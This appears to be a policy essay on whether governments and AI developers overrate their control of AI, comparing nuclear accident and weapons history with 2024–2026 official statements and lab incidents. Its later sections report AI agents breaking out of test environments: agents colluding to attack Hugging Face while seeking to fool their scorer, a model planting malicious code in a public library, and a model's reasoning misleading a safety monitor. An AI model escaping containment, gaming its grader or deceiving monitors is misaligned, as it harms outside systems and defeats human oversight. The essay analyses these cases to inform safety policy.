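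Japan's reactors lacked Chernobyl's particular flaw, but they shared a weakness with Three Mile Island, where a water-cooled reactor melted because its cooling failed, as later happened at Fukushima. Japan's error was to treat a real advantage over one foreign plant as proof of safety in general. A state with better AI engineers than its rival could make the same mistake. If its engineers halved a 60 percent risk of losing control, it would be right to think itself safer, but it would still face a 30 percent risk.

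Kurokawa called Fukushima a disaster "Made in Japan" and traced its causes to obedience, groupism and other habits of Japanese culture. That explanation may be partly true, but it lets every other country blame the accident on Japan's particular failings, as Japan had blamed Chernobyl on Soviet ones. Japan may also still be overconfident. A ten-year review of the accident from the International House of Japan (2026) describes a new safety myth emerging there.

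Fear of accidents did stop some countries from using nuclear power. Austria finished a power station but never switched it on, because voters narrowly rejected it in 1978. Italians voted against nuclear power the year after Chernobyl. The Soviet Union modified its reactors instead, and the three undamaged ones at Chernobyl were running again by the end of 1987. Austrians and Italians could vote on a risk they would bear, which would not be possible with a secret AI project.

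### Who can be trusted with nuclear weapons?

The belief that only some countries can be trusted with a dangerous technology is best documented for nuclear weapons. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who spent decades talking to American weapons scientists, calls it nuclear orientalism. He first wrote about it in *Orientalism and the Arms Race* (1991). His better-known 1999 article, *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination*, examines four common arguments for keeping the bomb from poorer countries: they cannot afford it, deterrence between them would be unstable, they lack the technical skill to keep it safe, and their governments are too immature.

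In a 2017 lecture published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, Gusterson gave examples from both the left and the right. Kenneth Adelman, a Reagan administration official, thought the real danger was "some miserable Third World country" using nuclear weapons out of desperation or incivility. A pamphlet from Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, warned that smaller nations with old grievances might lack the restraint that the United States *and the Soviet Union* had shown.

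The pamphlet praised Moscow, and it placed America above weaker countries but not above its main rival. If American officials thought about AI in the same way, they might trust China to control a superintelligence more than they would trust a smaller country to.

Gusterson replies that the difference is largely imaginary. Britain, France and the United States all acquired the bomb without any public debate, although some experts had argued that public opinion restrains democracies more. Richard Nixon told congressmen that he could pick up a telephone and millions of people would be dead within 25 minutes.

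Many of the newer nuclear powers have personalistic regimes. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott (2026) argues that their leaders are freer to act on common biases, including overconfidence, because institutions and public opinion restrain them less. Nixon's remark weakens this contrast with democracies for the decision to launch, which an American president can make alone. The contrast is more plausible for slower decisions, such as whether to start and fund a large project, because legislatures and agencies normally take part in them. But secrecy would remove some of those restraints even in a democracy.

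Most of this dispute is about who would use the bomb on purpose, but loss of control over AI is more like an accident. The American record on nuclear accidents is worse than Americans once thought. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched military archives for accidents and false alarms in the US nuclear forces and found many that few outsiders knew about. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the launch signal instead, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

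Sagan compared two theories. According to the first, organisations can run dangerous systems safely through good design, backup systems and training. According to the second, serious accidents are inevitable when a system is complex and its parts affect one another quickly, and backup systems can make this worse by adding complexity. The alarm in Wisconsin, for example, was itself a safety measure. Sagan thought the evidence fitted the second theory better.

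When a near-accident ends well, officials can take it as proof that their controls worked. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that people are too confident that nuclear crises can be controlled, partly because they have failed to learn from past crises and overlook the role of luck. He finds some sources of this overconfidence especially strong in France. This complicates any simple version of nuclear orientalism, because it means that nuclear-armed democracies differ in how well they understand the danger. It also suggests that overconfidence may be greatest in countries that came through a crisis without frightening moments of their own.

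Accidents sometimes changed what governments did. In January 1968 an American B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the air force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air, though it kept the bombers and the bombs. In other cases leaders understood the danger and accepted it. President Eisenhower let commanders in Europe respond to a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons without asking him first, although, as Eric Schlosser recounts in *Command and Control* (2013), he worried about someone doing "something foolish down the chain of command".

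### When one side's weapons really are safer

The United States has sometimes doubted its control over its own nuclear weapons. In 1960 members of Congress visiting bases in Europe found American bombs on allied aircraft with very few American guards. Partly in response, the Kennedy administration fitted weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a warhead from detonating until someone enters a code. Officials worried first about allies and American officers, and only later about Moscow.

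In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear of them and consider something similar. In 1971 the two governments agreed to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use. American officials evidently thought Soviet weapons might be less secure than their own, but they treated this as a problem for both countries, since an accidental Soviet launch would have hit American cities.

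It is harder to say whether they were right. For years the Soviet Union stored many of its warheads away from its missiles, under separate guard, so it had less need for electronic locks. Comparing only the locks would overstate the American advantage.

Other claims have better support. In his later debate with Kenneth Waltz, who dismissed fears about new nuclear states as ethnocentric, Sagan cited the bomb that Iraq was designing before the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors thought it so unstable that a rifle bullet might set it off. Sagan attributed the danger to the circumstances of new nuclear states, not to national character. They often have little money, few tests and a great need for secrecy, which would make it hard for any country to make its weapons safe. The United States had also deployed dangerous bombs early on. When a B-52 broke up over North Carolina in 1961, a single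 switch may have prevented one of its bombs from exploding.

In these histories, the claims that held up were about specific things an outsider could examine, such as a containment building or the design of a bomb. Claims about maturity or engineering culture were much less reliable. Comparable evidence about AI would include how a rival trains and tests its systems and who has the authority to stop them, all of which a secret project would hide. Sagan's explanation also gives a state some reason to think a rival's secret project would be less safe than an open one, but the same reasoning applies to the state's own secret project.

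### The calculation before the Trinity test

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb came much closer to asking the question that self-deterrence requires. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller told colleagues at a secret meeting in Berkeley, California, that the heat of a nuclear explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If each fusion released enough heat to set off more, the reaction could burn through the whole atmosphere. Toby Ord retells the episode in *The Precipice* (2020).

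The physicists tested this fear by calculation. The burning could spread only if fusion heated the air faster than the air lost energy as radiation. Hans Bethe soon found faults in Teller's first estimate. In a report dated 1946, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin concluded that the energy losses would exceed the gains at any temperature, even on assumptions that favoured burning. But they also noted that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and they recommended further work.

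Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, according to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck. The calculated risk, according to the article, was slightly lower. Bethe denied that anyone had found such a probability and said the reaction was impossible. If the figure reflects Compton's views, the threshold formula implies that he thought the disaster more than 300,000 times as bad as success was good. With a threshold that low, even a small doubt about the calculation should have stopped the test.

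Some doubt remained until the test on 16 July 1945. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior figure in the project, saw the flash last longer than he expected and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project at first, but Germany had surrendered two months earlier, so the physicists' confidence in their calculation explains the decision to go ahead better than that race does. They were right, but similar experts later made a serious mistake. In 1954 American weapons designers misjudged how one form of lithium would behave, and their Castle Bravo bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted.

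Hardly anyone asked whose scientists were better, because nitrogen in the air would behave the same way in an American or a German explosion. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the earth into a glowing star. This is a rare hint that the danger of a ruler's own weapon deterred him. But Speer wrote long after the war, and by his own account Germany gave up on a bomb mainly because it would take too long.

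A government considering a superintelligence would find the danger harder to judge than the physicists of 1945 did, because they could write down the process they feared and compare its energy gains and losses. Nobody has an equivalent equation for loss of control, so a government must rely much more on expert opinion and on tests of weaker systems. The danger would also depend partly on the builders' skill, which makes it easier for a state to believe that only its rival has to worry.

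After the accidents at Sverdlovsk, Three Mile Island and Thule, governments could still learn from what went wrong and move the plant, rewrite the rules or ground the bombers. The worst loss of control over AI might leave nobody able to respond. A misaligned AI might also hide its flaws, as a reactor cannot, by behaving well until it could resist correction. Years of safe operation would therefore be even weaker evidence of control than they were in Japan.

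## What do governments now say about controlling their own AI and their rivals' AI?

Officials in Washington, Beijing and London now often talk about keeping AI under control, but they seldom say how likely they think they are to fail. Outsiders have to infer this from speeches, regulations and magazine articles made for other purposes.

Officials' statements between 2024 and 2026 only weakly support the idea that each government expects to keep control of its own AI and expects its rival to lose control. American officials mostly fear that China will win and use AI to dominate others, which assumes that Chinese AI would do what its makers want. Chinese officials warn that AI in general could escape human control, and they seem to complain more about American pressure than about American carelessness. Direct claims that the other side is careless are harder to find, though each side has made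 at least one.

### What officials mean by "control"

When officials promise to control AI, they may mean laws that bind developers, authority over the people who use it, or the ability to correct the AI itself. A government could have strict laws and a clear chain of command and still be unable to correct its AI. Self-deterrence requires the government to fear this inability.

In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the memorandum reinforces a chain of command that runs from the American people through their president to the soldier in the field. This clarifies who is responsible for an AI's mistakes, but it would not help if the AI ignored everyone in the chain.

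Chinese sources also use "control" in more than one sense. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A month earlier, the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published three pieces under the title *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("What do we need more of as AI grows stronger?", 2026). In one of them, Yang Jianlei wants Chinese AI to be "independent and controllable" (自主可控), a stock phrase for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. A country could make all its own chips and still be unable to stop the AI running on them.

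### What governments say about their own AI

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, according to Rendall and colleagues. The commission presumably did not expect such a system to escape human control, though it may not have considered the danger. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also favoured speed. It called for the removal of "onerous regulations that hinder America's ability to lead", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

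Some people who wanted to develop AI quickly had an argument that doesn't depend on being confident they could control it. When the plan came out, Fortune (2025) reported that three senior White House officials were promoting rapid deployment and minimal regulation. "Accelerationists", who hold such views, argue that if superintelligence is inevitable, the United States should reach it first. This resembles the fatalism that Tierney found in Japan's leaders in 1941.

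The administration's position changed several times in 2026. In May Trump called off an order that many people had expected to rein in AI (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). In early June he issued an executive order on AI security along with the national security memorandum. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees more caution in these two directives, although both are also presented as speeding up AI adoption. In late July, after a model from the American company OpenAI had escaped from a test and attacked outside systems, Trump told a reporter, "We're looking at controls."

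By September, heads of American AI companies were calling for slower development and better regulation. Trump replied on social media that the only control or "guardrails" AI needed was a strong and smart president, which he said the country had "in spades" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). Read literally, this overestimates how much control a president would have over AI. A smart president can refuse to approve a dangerous project, but a president's intelligence would not make a misaligned AI obey.

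However, the post may not express a considered belief about AI. Scribner counts it as Trump's third objection in three days to calls for safety regulation, and in it Trump also told AI's critics to "BEWARE!", so it looks more like part of a domestic dispute over regulation. Two months later, Trump said that superintelligence "may be too super", a remark quoted in the title of the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

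Chinese official documents describe the danger in more detail. In September 2024, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, China released a safety framework which stated that nobody could rule out a future AI that would gather resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. A new version a year later added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and it made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. A commentary on the regulator's website explained that this principle concerned threats to human survival. The third version warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

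Chinese state media have published conflicting views of the danger of AI. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) presented an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under the heading "Better slow than sorry". In a June article, however, Yang wrote that AI is a tool of production with no independent consciousness, and that mistaken ideas about it, such as panic over machines replacing humans, could lead to strategic misjudgement.

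In mid-November, *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to jacquesthibs. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. Others may read it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy. The article does not call for slowing AI development, and some Chinese readers take the key term, 智能爆发, to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

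These admissions are evidence against the crudest version of the overconfidence claim, that Chinese officials regard loss of control as science fiction or as a purely American problem. But they are consistent with a wide range of risk estimates. If a government is willing to build AI when it puts its own risk of losing control below 10 percent, and it estimates that risk at 1 percent, it can honestly write that it cannot rule out losing control and still build. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as "a powerful but governable technology", which is probably how a government with a low estimate of its own risk would see it.

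Beijing may also find other fears more pressing. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), another column by Thorbecke, suggests that the government's more immediate fear is of people using AI to tear society apart. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks of AI, including one to the security of the political regime. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, considers China's pursuit of AI inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control.

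The Chinese Communist Party's need for control could strengthen self-deterrence. A party that puts its own rule first should see a superintelligence that obeys nobody as an enormous loss, so it should accept less risk of creating one. Hengesbaugh, in *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, also thinks that China has its own reasons to want stronger governance. But officials who have spent their careers controlling people and information may expect the same methods to work on AI, in which case they could care about keeping control and still think the risk of losing it is low.

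The British government has been more openly worried. In a speech on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might be close to improving itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office published the speech as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international compact on human oversight and independent checks. Since few people expect Britain to win a race to superintelligence, its government probably gives up less by issuing such warnings than Washington or Beijing would. The warnings are also weak evidence of how British officials would judge a British project.

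### What governments say about their rivals' AI

Most American warnings about Chinese AI concern what China would do with it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) gives a typical warning that a decisive Chinese advantage in AI would end American economic and military dominance, and perhaps Western liberal democracy.

The fear that China would use AI to dominate other countries fits badly with a belief that it would lose control of that AI, because China could not dominate anyone with a system that ignored its orders. An American official who thought a Chinese superintelligence had a 60 percent chance of escaping, for example, could expect Chinese dominance in at most 40 percent of the cases in which China built one. An official who talks as though dominance would follow almost automatically is assuming that Chinese engineers would solve a control problem that nobody has solved. That assumption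 is the reverse of overplacement, unless the official also assumes that American engineers would do even better.

Trump came closer to calling Chinese AI uncontrolled in July 2026. *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026) reports him saying that "China has virtually no controls". He added that he did not want to restrict American companies so much that "all of a sudden we come in second to China". He was talking about regulation, and he treated China's supposed lack of it as a reason to worry about China's speed. If he had expected Chinese AI to escape, he would have had a more urgent reason to mention the lack of controls.

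The remark was also inaccurate. In May 2026 China's internet regulator issued joint guidelines for AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and they list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Users should also keep the final say over an agent's decisions under the guidelines, according to The Straits Times. Such rules may do little in practice, but an American president who does not know about them is likely to misjudge how much care his rival takes.

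The nearest Chinese equivalent to Trump's remark appeared on *Qiushi*'s website five days earlier, in Zhong's (2026) commentary *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"). Zhong describes how OpenAI's models broke out of their test and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and compares them to a student who climbs out of the exam room and searches the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong argues that the United States leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety, that this is very likely to make AI get out of control, and that the escape is an example.

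Zhong blames the accident partly on the American system. Pettigrew expected this kind of explanation from people judging an outgroup, and it gives Chinese officials less reason to learn from the accident. Zhong also criticises the European Union for discouraging innovation with overly strict regulation, so a reader could easily conclude that China has found the right balance.

But Zhong does not claim that Chinese AI would stay under control. Zhong cites Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control completely, and urges all countries and leading companies to build safeguards. Zhong also wrote before August, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. That incident made it harder to blame such escapes on American attitudes alone.

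Chen Yixin's warning about American AI is more ambiguous. In September the minister warned that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, might seriously endanger the computer systems behind China's essential services, according to The Straits Times. The models could do this whether they were following an American attacker's instructions or had escaped human control, so it is unclear from the warning whether Chen thinks Americans can control them.

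### Who says there is a race?

American talk of beating China may not reflect what American officials believe if other people supplied the story. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that US-associated actors largely created the race narrative. His 2026 paper with three colleagues, *When the Chips Are Down*, presents technology companies and other "technology actors" as power brokers in the contest.

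Paul Triolo's 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, traces American chip restrictions on China to AI safety researchers' argument that governments could prevent misuse of AI by restricting access to powerful chips. Triolo writes that in 2021 and 2022 this concern came to focus on China, which, as an authoritarian state, might misuse AI or reach general intelligence first. Washington think tanks and Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, took up the idea, and in October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Leading American AI companies, which stood to benefit, then supported faster development at home and restrictions on Chinese rivals.

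On this account, fear of China was from the start a fear of how it would use AI. Triolo also points out that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to its military. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* adds that talk of a race obscures how differently China's state and society engage with AI. It attributes the difference partly to science's role in rescuing China from foreign aggression and partly to the state's need to control a rapidly changing society.

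Those who think the race is real can reply that China is plainly competing, no matter who first called it a race. Axios points to China's talent, political will and long-term investment, and argues that it mainly lacks the best chips. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, according to a count that Thorbecke cites. Yu (2026), who heads a Chinese state research institute, writes in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, an article on AI competition, that Xi has called faster AI development a strategic question for the country.

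This is good evidence that China wants to lead in AI, but much weaker evidence that it wants to build a superintelligence before anyone else. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are coming to expect AI as capable as people, but not AI far more capable. If Chinese officials think the same, they have little reason either to fear losing control of a superintelligence or to want one. Their restraint so far would be due to low expectations, and could end once they took the technology seriously.

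An AI arms race could become real even if companies first promoted the idea for profit. Triolo calls the race a self-fulfilling prophecy, because each side may act on the belief that the other is ahead. In 2025 he thought officials in Beijing had heard the American argument about decisive advantage but had probably not worked out its implications. The *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion suggests that some people close to the Party have now done so.

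### Belief, bargaining and politics

Public statements are weak evidence of what a government believes if it would make them regardless. Suppose a worried government has a 99 percent chance of declaring that AI must stay under human control, and a confident government has a 95 percent chance. An observer who started out thinking both kinds equally likely would be only 51 percent sure, after hearing the declaration, that the government was worried. Suppose instead that the observer sees the government halt one of its own projects, which half of worried governments but only a tenth of confident ones would do. The observer should then be 83 percent sure. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why actions that require a sacrifice deserve more weight than speeches.

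Bargaining explains some of the apparent contradictions in Chinese statements. Chinese officials have dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering", although their own safety framework describes much the same danger. According to Thorbecke, they see calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. A pause now would preserve the American lead, so Chinese officials have a reason to reject it even if they believe the warnings. Sheehan (2024) found that Beijing's concern about AI safety was rising but remained linked to geopolitical competition and the wish for technological progress.

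A government might exaggerate its fears for the same reason. An official who wants the other side to accept limits will stress that AI endangers everyone, and one who wants to look responsible abroad will talk about human control. Xi's speech in Shanghai had an international audience, whereas *Qiushi*'s readers are mainly Party members. That makes the journal's November warning more persuasive, because stressing the danger of AI to a domestic audience makes China's own plans look riskier. But the article came out days before Xi was due to meet Trump, and the Party may have wanted to prepare its members for an agreement.

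In the United States, domestic politics and lobbying probably distort the record more. Trump talked about new controls after an alarming incident, rejected them during an argument with company leaders, and talked about guardrails again after meeting Xi. His estimate of the risk may have changed over those four months, but so did his audience. Companies that want fewer rules or tighter limits on foreign competitors also have good reason to tell officials that China is about to win. Officials who repeat this argument may believe it, or they may only need the companies' support.

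The talks between Trump and Xi are hard to interpret for similar reasons. In Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump announced the next day that they would "do some joint guardrails". China's official record of the meeting gives few details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

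Even if both leaders signed an agreement on military decisions, outsiders would learn little about how far either trusts his own country's AI. A US president who was certain that American AI would obey could still want a human to approve every Chinese missile launch, and would have to accept the same rule for American launches in return.

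## Do AI developers overrate their control of their own systems?

A head of government would have to rely on the people building an AI to estimate the risk of losing control of it. In the European exercises, ministers depended on the fictional developer's account of what its model might do. If the developers of a secret superintelligence underestimate the risk, the government will probably underestimate it too.

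Developers could mislead a government in this way even if none of them were biased, because people who think a project is too dangerous tend not to work on it. Suppose experts' estimates of the risk average 20 percent, which is also the true figure, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If only those who put the risk below 15 percent are willing to join the project, their estimates will average about 10 percent. A government that wants to keep the project secret can consult few experts outside it.

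### "Better us than them"

Several AI companies began with the argument that somebody will build powerful AI, so it had better be somebody trustworthy. In May 2015 Sam Altman told Elon Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December. The email became public after Musk sued the company.

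The founders seem to have worried more about DeepMind keeping control of its AI than about DeepMind losing it. In a 2017 email, also released in the litigation, Ilya Sutskever recalled Musk's fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could use AI to set up a dictatorship. Sutskever objected that the terms Musk was demanding would let Musk do the same. If the founders showed overplacement, it was about their motives rather than their engineering. American officials who fear Chinese dominance reason in much the same way.

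Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. *Two Anthropics*, a commentator's essay, says they reasoned that powerful AI would arrive whether or not safety-minded developers took part, so such developers had to stay among the leaders. Competition over safety would then lead their rivals to improve too, which Amodei calls a race to the top. For example, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have done this.

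Leopold Aschenbrenner applied similar reasoning to countries in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that the United States needed a healthy lead over China partly so that it would have time to make its AI safe. A country that is two years ahead can spend some months on safety, but a country that is two months ahead cannot. However, a country that overestimates its control of its AI sees no reason to use its lead this way, however long the lead is.

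In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published two months before the second part, Amodei combined both lines of thought, writing that building AI too fast is reckless but that not building it may leave it to authoritarian powers. He therefore proposed that companies slow down and admit outside evaluators, and that democratic countries agree on common limits and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments too. In November he still considered a full pause undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. He added that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

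### What if some developers really are safer?

Amodei objects to the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Companies plainly differ in these respects. If a careful developer would run a 15 percent risk and a careless one 40 percent, and one of them is certain to build a superintelligence soon, everyone should hope it is the careful one.

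But even a developer that is right about being safer can make the world more dangerous by joining the race. Suppose that without the careful developer there was an even chance that nobody would build a superintelligence before it was safe to do so. The overall risk would then be half of 40 percent, or 20 percent. If the careful developer joins, makes an early superintelligence certain and has a 60 percent chance of building it first, the risk becomes

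0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 40% = 25%

Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field, and calls this a real tension. He thinks Anthropic's influence on other companies has been worth it.

"Better us than them" is much weaker as an excuse for breaking an agreement. If the rival is complying, the alternative to a state's own project is no superintelligence, so the state should compare its 15 percent risk with zero.

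Critics of Amodei's essays mostly accept that he means what he writes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disputes his statement that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development. No American lead over China is nearly that long, so the United States could not safely slow down for that long without an international agreement.

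Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent, because many would apply for jobs there if they earned a fifth of what the people around them earned. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government makes them.

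### Were the tests as closed as developers thought?

In 2026 a series of accidents gave outsiders a rare chance to compare what developers believed about their safeguards with what happened. To measure how well their models can hack, developers give them practice targets in a closed computer environment. In several of these tests, the models got into real systems belonging to other organisations.

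OpenAI's incident was the most serious. In July, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research describe this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. The agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

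OpenAI had tested the closed environment and believed it would hold. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company admits that its staff missed warnings. One team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that earlier activity was. They fixed part of the problem and restarted the tests, and the agents soon reached the internet again. OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

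OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It calculates that its current monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. This suggests that the agents were easier to control than the outcome implies, though the estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI now knows what to look for. OpenAI also seems to have relied too heavily on the closed environment. A government could make the same mistake with a superintelligence by developing a good safeguard and not using it where it seems unnecessary.

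For their outside investigation, Wijk and colleagues spent only six days in total at OpenAI, looked mostly at one week of the agents' activity, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment, and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where they noted it. One of them titled a personal post about the case *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, so developers were not the only ones who had expected better behaviour.

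Anthropic's models broke into outside systems for a different reason. The company told the models they had no internet access, and believed this was true, but an outside firm had set up the tests wrongly and left the models connected. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents, found by searching the records of 141,006 test runs. In August it found a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed.

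In its July report, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had said they thought the targets were simulated, but it withdrew this judgement in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning about whether the surroundings were real, and reckless pursuit of tasks. In the worst case, the model Claude Mythos 5 put malicious code into a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model became more likely to admit it might do harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

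Anthropic's first explanation was the more comforting one, because a wrong setting is easier to fix than a model's character. Pettigrew's theory of prejudice suggests that people blame their own side's failures on circumstances rather than character. Anthropic corrected itself within weeks and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements. But it also admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. When it tested a new monitor on the Mythos 5 run, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

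These failures do not prove that developers overestimate their control in everyday use. Anthropic and OpenAI had switched off some of their normal safeguards for the tests, and Anthropic found that other safeguards would have blocked its three main incidents. Anthropic's models never tried to hide what they had done. The incidents were also rare. The first three that Anthropic found involved six of 141,006 test runs, about one in 23,500. But a company that has watched thousands of uneventful runs may come to trust its safeguards too much, and one failure with a superintelligence might be enough to lose control of it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

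### Did only one developer fail?

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in a separate test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model was meant to have internet access in this test, so a wrong setting cannot have been the cause.

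Anthropic and its rival OpenAI made the same mistake because both relied on tests run by the same firm, Irregular. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular had told its models, like Anthropic's, that they had no internet access when they did. A government that consulted both companies at the time might have taken their agreement as confirmation, although neither had checked independently.

Amodei's response was the opposite of overplacement. He wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure, and that every leading developer should act as if it had happened to them. He was also thinking of Anthropic's own incidents. By then it would have been hard to defend a claim that only OpenAI's models could escape, so his response is weak evidence of how he compared the two companies before July.

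### What do outside graders think?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that in 2023 called for a pause on large AI experiments, publishes the best-known outside assessment of AI developers. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using American school grades from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The existential safety grade reflects how well a company has prepared to control future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

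| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | China | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F |
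| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F |

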